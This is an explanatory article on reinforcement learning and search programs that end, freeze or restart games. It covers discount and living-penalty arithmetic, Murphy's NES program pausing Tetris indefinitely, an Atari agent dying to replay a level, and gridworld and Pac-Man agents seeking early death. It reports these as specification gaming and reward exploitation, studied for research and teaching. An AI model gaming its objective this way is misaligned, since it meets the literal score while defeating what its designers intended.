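# Reinforcement learning agents and game-playing programs that end, freeze or restart the game instead of playing it

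## How a reward can make stopping better than playing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers often test it on games, which have rules, a score and a clear end. Most agents learn to play the game, but a few have learned to end it early, or to lose a life on purpose so that they can replay an easy stretch. Some programs do not learn but search ahead for the moves that most increase a chosen quantity, the objective function. They have done similar things, and one paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Such behaviour often earns the highest total reward, or the highest value of the objective function, even though it looks like a malfunction. A very small game can show how this happens.

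The game has a strip of thirteen squares, numbered 0 to 12, with a pit on square 0, a door on square 12 and a counter on square 1. On each turn the agent moves the counter one square left or right. The counter's position is the state, left and right are the actions, and the number the agent receives after each move is the reward. The reward is -1 for an ordinary move, 15 for the move through the door and 0 for the move into the pit. The pit and the door both end the game, and the counter then goes back to square 1. One run from start to end is an episode. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every square, such as "always right" or "always left". The -1 is a living penalty, a small negative reward per step that designers add to encourage the agent to finish quickly. A positive reward per step is called a living bonus or alive bonus, and is common in tasks where the agent has to stay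 upright.

Training aims to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. "Always right" makes ten ordinary moves and then goes through the door, for a return of -10 + 15 = 5. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying them by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the 15 at the door, ten steps away, adds only 5.23 to the sum. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents on Atari games generally do better when they maximise the discounted sum, even though researchers judge them by the undiscounted score.

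The value of a state is the return that an agent can expect from that state onwards. The pit and the door are terminal states: no reward counts after them, so their value is zero. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual convention, which treats the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, one that leads only to itself and gives no reward. In many learning algorithms, one line of code implements this. After each move by the agent, the algorithm shifts its estimate for the square the agent has just left towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next square. If the move ended the episode, the target is the reward alone.

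An agent that stops playing earns zero from then on. That is worse than playing on if the rewards for the remaining moves would add up to 5, but better if they would add up to -3.

### What ends an episode and what does not

In ordinary speech a game can "stop" in several ways that make very different contributions to the return.

| Event | What happens in the game | What still counts towards the return |
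|---|---|---|
| Losing a life | Play resumes, often from an earlier point | Everything that follows, unless the researchers end the training episode there |
| Losing the game | The environment resets | Nothing |
| Finishing a level | The next level begins, if there is one | The rewards of the next level, good or bad |
| Pausing | The game stands still until something resumes it | Whatever a paused step pays, often zero |
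| Reaching a time limit | The environment resets, whatever the agent was doing | Nothing if the limit belongs to the task; otherwise an estimate of what would have followed |

Atari researchers have handled lost lives in different ways. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the standard platform for testing agents on Atari 2600 games, ended an episode at game over or after five minutes of play. Mnih and colleagues, whose 2015 DQN was the first agent to reach human-level play on a large share of these games, ended each training episode when the agent lost a life. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) rebuilt DQN and tried ending episodes at a lost life and at game over. In Seaquest, the agent trained with episodes that ended at a lost life scored markedly higher throughout training. In Breakout, it improved much faster at first, but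 the other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, with more variance.

Their explanation depends on the value of zero given to the state after a lost life. Almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so a state worth zero is about as bad as a state can be, and the agent learns to avoid death above all else. The argument holds only when rewards are positive. In a game that gave a negative reward at every step, ending the episode at each lost life would let the agent stop the penalties by dying. Roderick and his co-authors also found it "difficult to imagine situations where the optimal policy would be to lose a life", but the Road Runner agent that dies to repeat level 1 may be one. *Dopamine* (2018), a paper on a software framework for experiments of this kind, leaves the setting off by default. The setting helps in some of the simpler games, but it hides the real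 consequences of losing a life from the agent. Machado and colleagues also recommend ending episodes only at game over.

Time limits raise a different problem. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues for a thirty-minute cap because play in games such as Kangaroo may otherwise loop forever. But such a cap is not part of the game. Farama's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, a note on a widely used software interface between agents and environments, separates termination, where the task itself ends, from truncation, where a time limit cuts it off. Only a terminal state should be valued at zero, since the task could have continued after truncation. In July 2022 Farama checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" and found that only one made this distinction. Under a living penalty, treating truncation as termination makes idleness look better than it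 is, because the time limit appears to cancel penalties the agent would otherwise keep receiving.

When the time limit is part of the task, the agent's observations need to include the time remaining. Pardo and colleagues show this with a two-state game that stops after a fixed number of steps. In the starting state, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1. Jumping leads to a trap it cannot leave, where every further step gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, so that the game ends before the agent receives any penalty. An agent that doesn't observe the time remaining cannot learn this policy, and if the game lasts more than one step, the best it can do is never jump.

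### Ending now against going on

Suppose that ending the episode now pays T. Going on pays r on each of n steps and after that a final amount G. With discount factor g the n steps add up to r(1 - g^n)/(1 - g), the sum of a geometric series, and G shrinks to g^n G. Ending is therefore the better move when

T > r(1 - g^n)/(1 - g) + g^n G

or, without discounting, when T > nr + G.

On the strip, each move gives r = -1, the door is n = 10 moves away and gives G = 15, and the pit gives T = 0. Without discounting, going on to the door is worth 5, which is better than the pit's 0. At g = 0.9, the ten moves contribute -6.51 and the prize contributes 5.23, so going on is worth -1.28. The pit is now the best choice, and an agent that has learned the game perfectly will step into it on its first turn. At g = 0.99, going on is worth 4.00 and the door is the best choice again; the switch happens at a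 value of g between 0.93 and 0.94. Judged by the undiscounted score, the agent at g = 0.9 gives up 5 points for no reason, but its discounted sum is 1.28 higher than if it had gone on. A penalty of 1 for the pit would not change its choice, because -1 is still better than -1.28, but a penalty of 2 would.

Now suppose r is +1, a living bonus, and the counter is on square 11 beside a door that gives a reward of only 5. The agent can go through and collect 5. It can also move back and forth between squares 10 and 11 for ten moves, which is worth 6.51 at g = 0.9, and then go through for a discounted 1.74. The total, calculated from the unrounded values, is 8.26. After those ten moves it faces the same choice, so it never goes through. Moving back and forth forever is worth r/(1 - g), here 10, so the agent ends the episode only if the door's reward is greater than that. Without discounting or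 a time limit, no finite reward is large enough to make it go through.

Even when the per-step bonus r is positive, ending the game can be the better move if a large enough loss lies ahead. With r = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, ten steps of bonus followed by a loss of 20 are worth 6.51 - 6.97 = -0.46, which is less than the 0 from exiting immediately.

Experiments by Pardo and colleagues include both penalties for moving and bonuses for staying alive. In one of their grid games, each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, two goals give 50 and 20, and the episode lasts three steps. An agent that knows the remaining time heads for a goal if it can reach one and otherwise stays where it is, which is the correct policy. In their simulated control tasks, an agent that didn't know the remaining time and didn't discount future rewards learned to hold its position and collect the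 bonus for staying alive.

So far the agent has known n, r and G. A learning agent has only estimates from its own attempts, and a search program can take into account only the future moves it examines. If the counter has never reached the door, the agent's estimates don't include the 15, and each step to the right seems only to add a penalty. Such an agent may settle on the pit even at g = 0.99, where the door is much better. Going a few squares further before turning back adds more penalties, so every small change to the policy makes it worse. Researchers call this a local optimum. An observer would see the same leap into the pit as at g = 0.9, but better exploration would correct the leap at 0.99 and only make the one at 0.9 more reliable, because there the pit is the better choice.

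### Freezing and restarting

Some programs pause the game forever instead of ending it. Suppose a loss of L lies n steps ahead and a paused game gives no reward. Playing on is worth the discounted points still to come minus g^n L, and pausing forever is worth 0, so pausing is better whenever those points total less than g^n L. A frozen game gives a reward of 0 at every step, as an absorbing state does, so the pause button in effect adds a second ending, worth 0, to a game whose official ending has a reward of -L. A living penalty that continued during the pause would lower the value of pausing. At -1 per step and g = 0.9, an endless pause has a value of -10, which is worse than an immediate loss of 9.

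An agent can also maximise its score by stalling. Machado and colleagues point out that this happens in some Atari games when an agent gets stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignores what a human player would take to be the aim.

An agent can restart by dying only if the death does not end the episode. Let D be the penalty for dying, B the value of beginning again from wherever the game puts the player, and C the value of carrying on. Dying is the better move when B - D > C, with B discounted for the number of steps the death takes. If beginning again is worth 10, the penalty is 2 and the agent can expect only 3 from the next level, then dying is worth 8 and carrying on is worth 3. C depends on the agent's skill as well as on the rules, so an agent that plays the next level badly gains more from going back than a good player would. The number of lives limits how often the agent can do this.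 If the researchers treat each lost life as the end of the episode, the agent no longer receives B, so dying is worth -2 and the agent carries on.

### Specification gaming

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They attribute it to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and they expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weak one misses. This account fits the leap into the pit at g = 0.9 if the discount factor counts as part of the specification. It does not fit the leap at g = 0.99, where the door was the better choice under the objective but the agent failed to find it. Lists of odd agent behaviour tend to mix these two kinds of failure, which cannot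 be distinguished from a video clip.

Many of the cases became widely known through *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue that Victoria Krakovna, the article's first author, compiled in 2018 from several older lists. By April 2020 it held around 60 examples, each with a title, a short description and a pointer to the original source. The Tetris program and the Road Runner agent get one line each. According to its entry, the Road Runner agent kills itself at the end of level 1 "to avoid losing in ...". Entries this short leave out the reward per step, the penalty for losing a life and the discount factor, so readers have to consult the original reports to tell whether the agent gained by staying out of level 2 or by collecting the points of level 1 twice.

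## The Tetris program that paused the game and left it paused

The program that paused Tetris is a general program for playing games on the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), a 1980s home console. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes how it works and what it did on seven games. The paper came out on 1 April in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a spoof computer science conference, and is full of jokes, but the program is real and its source code is public.

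The program searches instead of learning, trying out button presses on a simulated console. Murphy tuned it on Super Mario Bros. and kept the same settings for the other games. He reports the first run of each of those games, so the Tetris pause was seen in a single run.

Such a search is practical partly because the console's main memory holds only 2,048 bytes, each a number from 0 to 255, and games tend to keep things like the score or the number of lives at fixed places in it. The console draws 60 frames a second and reads its eight buttons once per frame. An emulator, which imitates the console on an ordinary computer, also makes the search practical because the same buttons on the same frames always produce the same game. The program can save the game, try something for a few seconds and go back.

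### Working out what to increase

A program called learnfun derives an objective function for each game from a short recording of a person playing, so Murphy did not write the functions himself. His recording of Super Mario Bros. lasts about 4,000 frames, a little over a minute. His working assumption is that a player who is winning makes some number in memory go up.

A single byte is rarely enough to measure progress in a game. When Mario advances from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number falls from 4 to 1. The pair of world and level always rises as he advances if the world is compared first and the level only breaks ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words the same way. To compare two moments of a game, one finds the first entry in a list of memory locations where they differ. The moment with the larger number there ranks higher.

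Tetris offers a good small example. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a hobbyists' list of what each byte of the game's memory holds, shows that the score occupies three bytes with two decimal digits in each, lowest digits first. Here are four invented moments, with two of the score bytes and the byte for the column of the falling piece:

| Score | Byte 0054 (thousands and hundreds) | Byte 0053 (tens and ones) | Byte 0040 (column) |
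|---|---|---|---|
| 1,150 | 11 | 50 | 5 |
| 1,199 | 11 | 99 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 12 | 0 | 7 |
| 1,204 | 12 | 4 | 5 |

learnfun builds an ordering one location at a time. The first location must never fall from one moment to the next. Byte 0053 falls from 99 to 0 and byte 0040 from 5 to 3, which leaves byte 0054. The next location has to hold up only where the first one ties, that is, between the first two moments and between the last two. Byte 0053 rises both times and can join the list. Byte 0040 falls both times and can't. The ordering (0054, 0053) now ranks all four moments by score, although learnfun has no information about what a score is. With no ties left to break, it stops.

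When several locations qualify, learnfun picks one at random, which can produce useless orderings. For example, a counter that goes up by one every frame never falls, so learnfun may pick it first. No two moments then tie, so the list ends there and the ordering measures only the passing of time. Tetris has a frame counter, which is two bytes long on Data Crystal's map and can run for 65,536 frames, or about eighteen minutes, before it returns to zero.

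Few interesting orderings hold over an entire recording, since even a good player sometimes has to walk Mario to the left. learnfun therefore makes a little over a hundred of them from different samples: 50 from the whole recording, three from each tenth of it, and the rest from frames spaced 100, 250 or 1,000 apart. To weight each ordering, it sorts the distinct values the ordering took during the recording and uses them to place every moment on a scale from 0 to just under 1. The weight is the position at the end minus the position at the start, or zero if the ordering finishes lower than it began.

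This weighting does not remove timers. A counter that rises on every frame of a 4,000-frame recording gets a weight of 0.99975, while a score that climbs through 21 values gets 0.95. A timer fits Murphy's description of the ideal objective, which starts at its minimum, ends at its maximum and increases steadily in between.

### Choosing ten frames at a time

learnfun also cuts the recording into what Murphy calls motifs, runs of ten frames of input, and counts how often each occurs. Ten frames last a sixth of a second, about as fast as a person can change buttons. Without motifs the search would have to consider 256 combinations of buttons on every frame, most of which no player would ever press. When Murphy tried that, Mario at best twitched on the spot.

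The second program, playfun, plays the game. It keeps 40 candidate futures, each a sequence of inputs between 50 and 800 frames long that it builds from motifs. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It takes the first ten frames of every future as a possible next move. If two futures begin alike, it makes up the number to 40 with random motifs.
2. From the current state of the game it plays each possible move and, after it, each of the 40 futures in turn. That makes 1,600 trial runs.
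3. It compares the memory at the end of each trial with the memory at the start. A move's score counts only the futures in which the objectives rise, so it can't be negative.
4. It commits to the move with the highest score, and the game advances by ten frames.
5. It also scores each future over all 40 moves, this time counting losses as well as gains. It throws away the five worst and replaces another seven with altered copies of the best.

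Occasionally playfun also goes back several hundred frames and looks for a better way to play them. The whole process takes about an hour for every 1,000 frames, or sixteen seconds of play.

The optimism in step 3 corrected an early version that judged a state partly by the worst of several random futures. In that version, Mario learned to jump cleanly over enemies but hesitated at medium-sized pits, because at least one random future always ended with him falling in. Murphy came to think that the worst future was the wrong measure, because a player who has found a good future doesn't have to follow a bad one. Losses still count in step 5, where they affect which futures are kept.

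In Super Mario Bros., very little changes in memory when Mario dies, and the objectives register the loss only when the game puts him back at a checkpoint. A future that stops before then ends on what looks like a healthy state. Murphy notes that the program can't avoid death unless its longest futures run past this delay, and he regrets having to set their 800-frame limit by hand.

### The Tetris run

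The program spent the first several seconds of the run going into the menu and back out to the title screen. Once pieces started to fall, it placed them worse than chance would, in Murphy's judgement, and cleared no lines. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and did not resume. Murphy's comment, "Truly, the only winning move is not to play," alludes to the film *WarGames*.

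Murphy tentatively suggests that the program stacked pieces quickly instead of fitting them together because placing a piece may earn a few points, which probably look like progress. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that completes no line earns points only if the player holds the Down button until it locks into place, roughly one for each row it travels. But the incentive may not have depended on points. Data Crystal lists counters for each of the seven kinds of piece, which go up as new pieces arrive. Any ordering that included these counters would have favoured fast stacking even if the score never changed.

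Clearing lines would still have earned more points. A single line at the starting level is worth 40 points, at least twice what a player normally gets for pushing one piece all the way down. But a line takes at least three well-placed pieces, and playfun builds its futures from motifs without regard to the shape of the stack. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, a detailed study of the game's code, reports that a piece at the slowest speed falls one row every 48 frames. It therefore needs more than 800 frames to cross an empty board, so even the longest future would end before the piece landed unless a motif pressed Down. Playfun stacked badly because its search failed to find better play, which existed and which the objectives would very likely have registered.

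As the stack grows, pieces have less distance to fall. At the same speed, a piece that appears on top of a nearly full board can lock within 48 frames, and the game ends once a piece locks over squares that are already full. The game can now end within almost every future the program simulates. Murphy saw "a tiny amount of tetris-like gameplay" at this stage and says this was "probably" the reason, but by then the position was close to lost.

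### Why pausing scored best

Murphy observed the pause and its timing, and he knew that the Start button was among the program's motifs. He did not rerun the game with anything changed, so no experiment isolates the cause. His only comment on the pause was that the game was about to end. Any further explanation has to be inferred from how the program works.

The program was able to pause Tetris because its motifs included the Start button, almost by accident. The player presses Start to get through the menus, and learnfun cut those presses into motifs along with the player's other inputs. During play, the same button pauses the game. The program could therefore select a pause without any concept of pausing, by trying a motif that contained Start and comparing the memory afterwards.

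The timing suggests that the approaching game over triggered the pause. If pausing itself had scored well, the program could have paused when the board was empty. As long as some futures still included pressing Start in time to prevent the loss, it could keep placing pieces and gain whatever they added to the objectives. It needed to pause only when ten more frames of play would have decided the game. This is an inference, but it fits what Murphy saw better than any account that leaves out the loss.

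The objective function could not include a penalty for elapsed time, like the living penalty on the strip of squares, because learnfun can use only numbers that go up. Many games put pressure on the player with a clock that counts down to zero, but such a clock can't contribute to any ordering except by accident.

Waiting may even have counted as progress under the program's learned objectives. While developing playfun, Murphy sometimes found that "press no buttons" had crowded out all the other motifs, so that every future consisted of waiting. He blamed frame counters and the music cursor, the number that records how far the background music has played, because both go up while the player does nothing. He then capped the weight of any one motif and kept some futures completely random. He discusses pausing specifically in Bubble Bobble, where he thinks a paused game probably looks like modest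 progress because the music cursor is still advancing. For Tetris, he reports only that the learned objectives appear to include frame counters, judging by lines in his graph that climb smoothly through the whole recording. He did not check whether those counters kept climbing during the pause.

Some of the memory certainly changes while Tetris is paused. The game picks its pieces with a number that it scrambles on every frame, and in *Pause Manipulation Showcase*, trapmix21 (2021) got chosen pieces by pausing for the right number of frames. But a scrambled number goes down as often as up, so it is useless in an ordering. The frame counter is a better candidate, though it is unconfirmed.

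An invented example shows how much the timers could have mattered. Suppose that a future's score is the total weight of the orderings that rose minus the total weight of those that fell, that timers add a weight of 5, and that losing the game lowers orderings with a weight of 20. A future that stays paused then scores 5. One in which the game is lost scores 5 - 20 = -15, which the optimistic score in step 3 does not count. If 30 of the 40 futures would leave a paused game alone and the other ten would resume it and lose, pausing scores 150 and playing on scores 0. Without the timers, a paused future scores 0 and a lost one is still not counted, so both moves score 0 and step 3 does not favor either.

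Even then the program might have paused. Step 5 counts losses, so futures that play on into defeat would still disappear, while futures that keep the game paused would survive and multiply. The possible next moves are the first moves of the surviving futures, so pausing would come to dominate the choices. The counters could have made the pause more likely without being necessary for it.

Every ten frames, the program had to choose again whether to stay paused. Pressing Start once more would have resumed the game, and some of the random futures probably included that press, but resuming always led to the same loss within about a second. Murphy reports that the program left the game paused but doesn't say for how long. Popular retellings say "forever", which is a fair extrapolation from a run that somebody eventually stopped. At an hour of computing per 1,000 frames, the frame counter would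 have taken more than two and a half days to return to zero.

In the position its own stacking had produced, the program probably had no better option than pausing. A stronger search over the same buttons and objectives would have reached such a position much later, but it would have paused there too, so the pause itself doesn't show that the search was weak.

### Pauses that ended: Bubble Bobble

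In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused repeatedly but resumed each time. The player controls Bub, a small dinosaur who traps monsters in bubbles and pops them, and must clear each cave to reach the next. The program did little to avoid dying until its last life, when it began pausing if the situation looked bad. Once it waited about a thousand frames, or seventeen seconds, until it found a good future, then resumed and quickly killed three monsters.

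The monsters also stand still during a pause, so waiting does not improve Bub's position, but it gives playfun time to search that its main loop does not otherwise allow. The program has to commit to ten frames in every round, even if it has found nothing worth doing, which is a serious handicap when Bub is in danger. While the game is paused, those frames do no harm, and playfun can keep changing its set of futures. In each round, it uses up the beginnings of the old futures, discards the five worst and makes seven altered copies of the best. Over a thousand frames, that comes to a hundred rounds, about 500 discarded futures and 700 altered copies.

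A pause also shifts the timing of the futures already on the list. If a future contains a Start press, the moves after it reach the game at a different moment or are lost until the next Start press. Murphy thinks the program benefited from this too.

The program played Bubble Bobble better than he had expected and got further than his own recording, which stops at the beginning of level 4. He ended the run on level 5 because the pauses were becoming too frequent and he wanted to try other games before the conference deadline.

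This suggests that the pauses in Bubble Bobble and Tetris differed mainly in whether an escape existed. In Bubble Bobble, some sequence of buttons could still get Bub out of trouble, and random variation produced it after a hundred rounds. In Tetris, the stack was at the top of the board and the next piece was already fixed, so there may have been no such sequence. The program would then have kept replacing its futures indefinitely without producing one that made resuming look worthwhile. Both pauses could have begun for the same reasons, and nothing in the program detects whether a pause will ever help.

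### Keeping or banning the Start button

Murphy is reluctant to prevent pausing by banning the Start button once play has begun, although he complains that it "often shows up in gameplay in annoying ways". The button seemed to serve a purpose in Bubble Bobble, and a ban would go against his aim of a method that needs no knowledge of the particular game. He proposes instead that the main loop should be able to choose an empty move, so that it can renew the futures without advancing the game.

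In Bubble Bobble, letting the program skip a turn would serve the same purpose more cleanly, because no frames would pass and so no counter could make the wait look like progress. It is not clear that this would help in Tetris. In a lost position, the program could skip one turn after another, and the game would still never end, while the computer kept searching without producing new frames. Start would also remain among the motifs unless someone removed it.

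Antithesis, a software-testing company that also uses NES games as exercises, did ban the Start button. In 2026, an engineer there described how the company's search program plays the same version of Tetris on the same emulator that Murphy used. The program had to press Start to get past the opening screen, but it never pressed the button again.

The engineer also wrote the objective by hand:

score = -(level + 50) × bubbles² + 10 × depth + 30 × lines + 50 × readiness + game score

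Here "bubbles" are empty squares trapped under or between pieces, "depth" is the total of how far down the board each piece came to rest, and "readiness" rewards a stack that is ready to clear four lines at once. Murphy's program earned its small gains by stacking badly, which the bubbles term would penalize heavily. The search calculates this score only when a new piece is ready to drop, and it groups saved games by the number of pieces so far and the column of the last one. A paused game produces no new pieces, so it could never reach a later group or earn anything. Pausing would probably not have helped this search even if it had been allowed to press Start.

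An early version with nearly random inputs cleared only a few lines, but in 2026 the program played through all 256 levels until the level counter returned from 255 to 0. The hand-written objective and the ban on pausing don't explain all of this improvement, because the company also gave the program moves designed for Tetris and organised its search differently.

A mistake in the engineer's handwritten objective stopped the search at level 160 for a long time, whatever he tried. The game stores the number of cleared lines in two bytes, and his code misread the higher one, so the count appeared to drop from 1,599 to 1,000 when the program cleared the next line. The search therefore treated every game that got past that point as worse and discarded it. One of Murphy's orderings over the same two bytes would have avoided this problem, because it only compares the bytes before and after, and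 the higher byte rises from 15 to 16.

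## Agents that die early because every step costs them: the gridworld, Pac-Man and the wolf

Murphy's Tetris program had no way to count elapsed time as a loss, so it lost nothing when a game stood still forever. Designers often add a penalty for each step, because an agent rewarded only at the end of a maze otherwise gets the same undiscounted return whether it takes ten moves or ten thousand. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses a penalty of 0.04 per step for this reason. In a Pac-Man game that students program for an AI course at Berkeley, the player loses a point for each move, and a comment in the code calls this a "Penalty for waiting around".

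The penalty for each step stops when the agent dies, just as it does when the agent reaches the goal. A small penalty leads the agent to take a shorter route to the goal, but a large enough one leads it to take the nearest way to end the episode, even if that means dying.

### A corridor with two exits

Suppose a corridor has a good exit worth 1 at one end and a bad exit worth -1 at the other. The agent stands three steps from the good exit and one step from the bad one. Every move works as intended, each step costs c, and there is no discounting. Walking to the good exit gives 1 - 3c, and walking to the bad one gives -1 - c. The bad exit is the better choice when -1 - c > 1 - 3c, or c > 1.

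| Cost per step | Return at the good exit | Return at the bad exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.88 | -1.04 |
| 0.5 | -0.5 | -1.5 |
| 1 | -2 | -2 |
| 1.5 | -3.5 | -2.5 |

With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the agent gets a negative return even on its best route, but it should still walk to the good exit. A negative return is a reason to stop only if stopping loses less. The pit in the strip game was worth 0, so it was better than any route with a negative return. The bad exit here gives −1, so the step penalty has to be larger before the agent should take it.

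More generally, the limit on c is the difference between the two exits' values divided by the difference between their distances. In the corridor, that is 2/2, or 1. If the good exit were 21 steps away instead of three, the limit would fall to 0.1. A penalty that is harmless in a small maze can therefore make early death the best policy in a large one, even if the rewards stay the same.

### The textbook gridworld

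Russell and Norvig use a grid four squares wide and three high. The good and bad exits are next to each other and again have values of 1 and -1.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | | | | +1 |
| Row 2 | | wall | | -1 |
| Row 1 | start | | | |

The chapter names squares by column and then row, so the start is (1,1) and the bad exit is (4,2). The agent moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.8, and slips to the left or right of that direction with probability 0.1 each. If it runs into a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. It receives the step reward for every square it occupies before it reaches an exit. Rewards are not discounted, so reaching the good exit after ten steps at -0.04 each gives a return of 0.6.

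Only the step reward changes in the table below. The thresholds come from the textbook's third edition. They differ between editions, so anyone citing them should name the edition.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| -1.6284 or less | Go to the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| -0.4278 to -0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the good exit and risk slipping into the bad one |
| -0.04 | Take the long way round from (3,1), but accept some risk on other squares |
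| Between -0.0221 and 0 | Take no risk of entering the bad exit |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits |

The chapter gives the ranges of the step reward for which four policies are best, and mentions six more policies that are best for other ranges. The policy for a step reward of -0.04 is one of those six.

When each step has a reward of -0.04, an agent at (3,1), two squares below the square beside the good exit, does slightly better by taking the long way than the shortcut. The shortcut goes up through (3,2) and takes three moves if nothing goes wrong. The long way goes left and around the wall and takes seven, and the four extra moves lower the total reward by 0.16. On the shortcut, however, the agent has to move up from (3,2), where each attempt has a 0.1 chance of a slip into the bad exit and a 0.1 chance of leaving the agent in place to try again. The total chance of slipping into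 the bad exit before getting past it is therefore one in nine. That slip lowers the total reward by about 1.92, the difference between the exit's -1 and the next square's value of 0.918, so the risk lowers the expected total by about 0.21. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes on the same grid, gives the expected value of the next square as 0.651 for a move left and 0.632 for a move up.

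When the penalty for each step is below about 0.02, the best move from (3,2) is left, straight into the wall. The agent stays put eight times out of ten and slips up or down the other two, so it takes five turns on average to get away. It can't slip into the bad exit, because slips only go at right angles to the intended move. Five turns at 0.02 add up to a penalty of only 0.1, so the repeated bumping is worthwhile, though someone watching might take it for a fault in the program.

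When the step reward is above zero, the agent gains from every step and never leaves. Without discounting, every policy that makes the safe move on the three squares next to an exit is optimal, because all such policies earn infinite total reward. The living bonus in the strip game had the same effect, and discounting limits it here in the same way. With a step reward of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.99, staying forever is worth only 0.1, so the good exit becomes attractive again.

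### How the bad exit becomes the best one

The change from seeking the good exit to taking the nearest one happens one square at a time. It begins in the corner at (4,1), directly below the bad exit. If the agent moves up, it enters the exit with probability 0.8 and slips to (3,1) with probability 0.1. If it moves left, those two probabilities swap. In both cases it stays in the corner with probability 0.1. The expected value of moving up therefore exceeds that of moving left by 0.7 × (-1 - V), where V is the value of (3,1). Moving up is better once V falls below -1, the value of the bad exit.

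Solving the chapter's equations for this square and two of its neighbours gives the step reward at which the best move from each square switches to heading for the bad exit. The corridor rule gives the values in the column without slips.

| Square | Steps to the bad exit | Steps to the good exit | Switch without slips | Switch with slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,1) | 1 | 4 | -0.67 | -0.45 |
| (3,1) | 2 | 3 | -2 | -1.56 |
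| (3,2) | 1 | 2 | -2 | -1.65 |

Slips make the agent switch to the bad exit at a smaller penalty per step, because the longer route then takes more steps on average than the map shows. The agent switches at a much smaller penalty in the corner than in the other squares, because the good exit is three steps farther from the corner than the bad exit is, instead of one.

Even before the step penalty is large enough to change the best move at (3,1), it changes the agent's route from the start. The agent can reach the good exit in five moves, either up the left side or along the bottom and up past the bad exit. If it first moves up, the game lasts another 5.28 moves on average and ends at an exit worth 0.97 on average, since the agent rarely falls into the bad one. If it first moves right, the averages are 4.74 moves and 0.58. The bottom route is shorter on average partly because some slips along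 it end the game. It gives up 0.39 of expected exit reward to save 0.54 of a move, which is worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 0.73 per step. Between about 0.73 and 1.56, the agent still aims for the good exit from the start but takes the route where it is more likely to die. Above that, it deliberately walks along the bottom row towards the bad exit.

Two of these switching points differ slightly from those in the third edition. The equations give -0.4526 instead of -0.4278 for the lower end of the edition's "shortest route" range, and -1.6497 instead of -1.6284 for the step reward below which the agent heads for the nearest exit from every square. The second difference helps resolve a disagreement between the chapter and Gao's notes. For step rewards below -1.6284, Gao has the agent on (3,2) head for the good exit two steps away, because that is better on average than taking the bad exit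 one step away. This is correct between -1.6284 and -1.6497, where the advantage is at most about 0.02, but at a step reward of -2 the bad exit is clearly better, as the textbook's description implies.

The best policy is the same whether the step penalty is attached to squares or to moves. Hahsler attaches it to moves in *MDP*, a worked version of the grid in the programming language R, so the last move into an exit gives only 1 or -1, with no step penalty. This raises every value by the size of the penalty, such as 0.04 when each step gives -0.04, but it favors neither exit because every route ends with exactly one move without a penalty.

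The early deaths in this gridworld are optimal, because the calculation uses the true probabilities of slipping and covers as many future steps as necessary. A learning agent that learned to take the bad exit at a step reward of -2 would have learned the task correctly.

### Pac-Man and the nearest ghost

In the Berkeley exercise, students write a program that controls Pac-Man in a maze with pellets to eat and ghosts to avoid. The course's creators, including John DeNero and Dan Klein, wrote the game, and other universities have adopted it. A copy of the code on DagsHub, a site where programmers share projects, contains the scoring rules. Pac-Man loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for each pellet and gains a further 500 for eating the last one. If a ghost catches him, he loses 500 points and the game ends. After eating a special capsule, he can also eat ghosts for a limited time, gaining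 200 points for each.

One program that students write uses minimax search, a standard method for games between two opponents. It looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes that the ghosts always make the move that is worst for Pac-Man. At a depth of 3, it searches three moves by Pac-Man, each followed by a move from every ghost. By default, it rates each line of play by the game score at the end. It plays the move with the best guaranteed result, then searches again.

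James Madison University's *Project 3*, which sets the exercise for its own students, asks them to run this program at depth 3 on a small map called trappedClassic. Pac-Man runs into the closest ghost. According to the assignment, the "constant penalty for living" makes the quickest death the best one once the search finds no way to survive. The scores for different endings within three moves show how this happens:

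| Line of play | Score |
|---|---|
| Caught on the first move, no pellet eaten | -501 |
| Caught on the second move, no pellet eaten | -502 |
| Caught on the third move, no pellet eaten | -503 |
| Caught on the third move after eating one pellet | -493 |
| Alive after three moves, no pellet eaten | -3 |

If the ghosts can catch Pac-Man on every line of play and no pellet is within reach, the quickest death has the highest score, by one point out of five hundred. A single pellet on the way would make up for ten moves of delay, and a line on which Pac-Man survived would score 498 points more than the quickest death. The living penalty in this game can break ties between deaths, but it is far too small to make death better than a fair chance of survival.

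The fixed search depth makes that role more prominent. Every line on which Pac-Man survives for three moves loses the same 3 points, whatever he does in the meantime, so the penalty affects only how lines that end the game early compare with lines that don't. It therefore does little to prevent the waiting around it is named for. James Madison University's assignment warns that on larger maps this program is good at staying alive but poor at winning, and that Pac-Man may thrash about right beside a pellet without eating it. Within a three-move search, he scores the same whether he eats the pellet now or two moves later.

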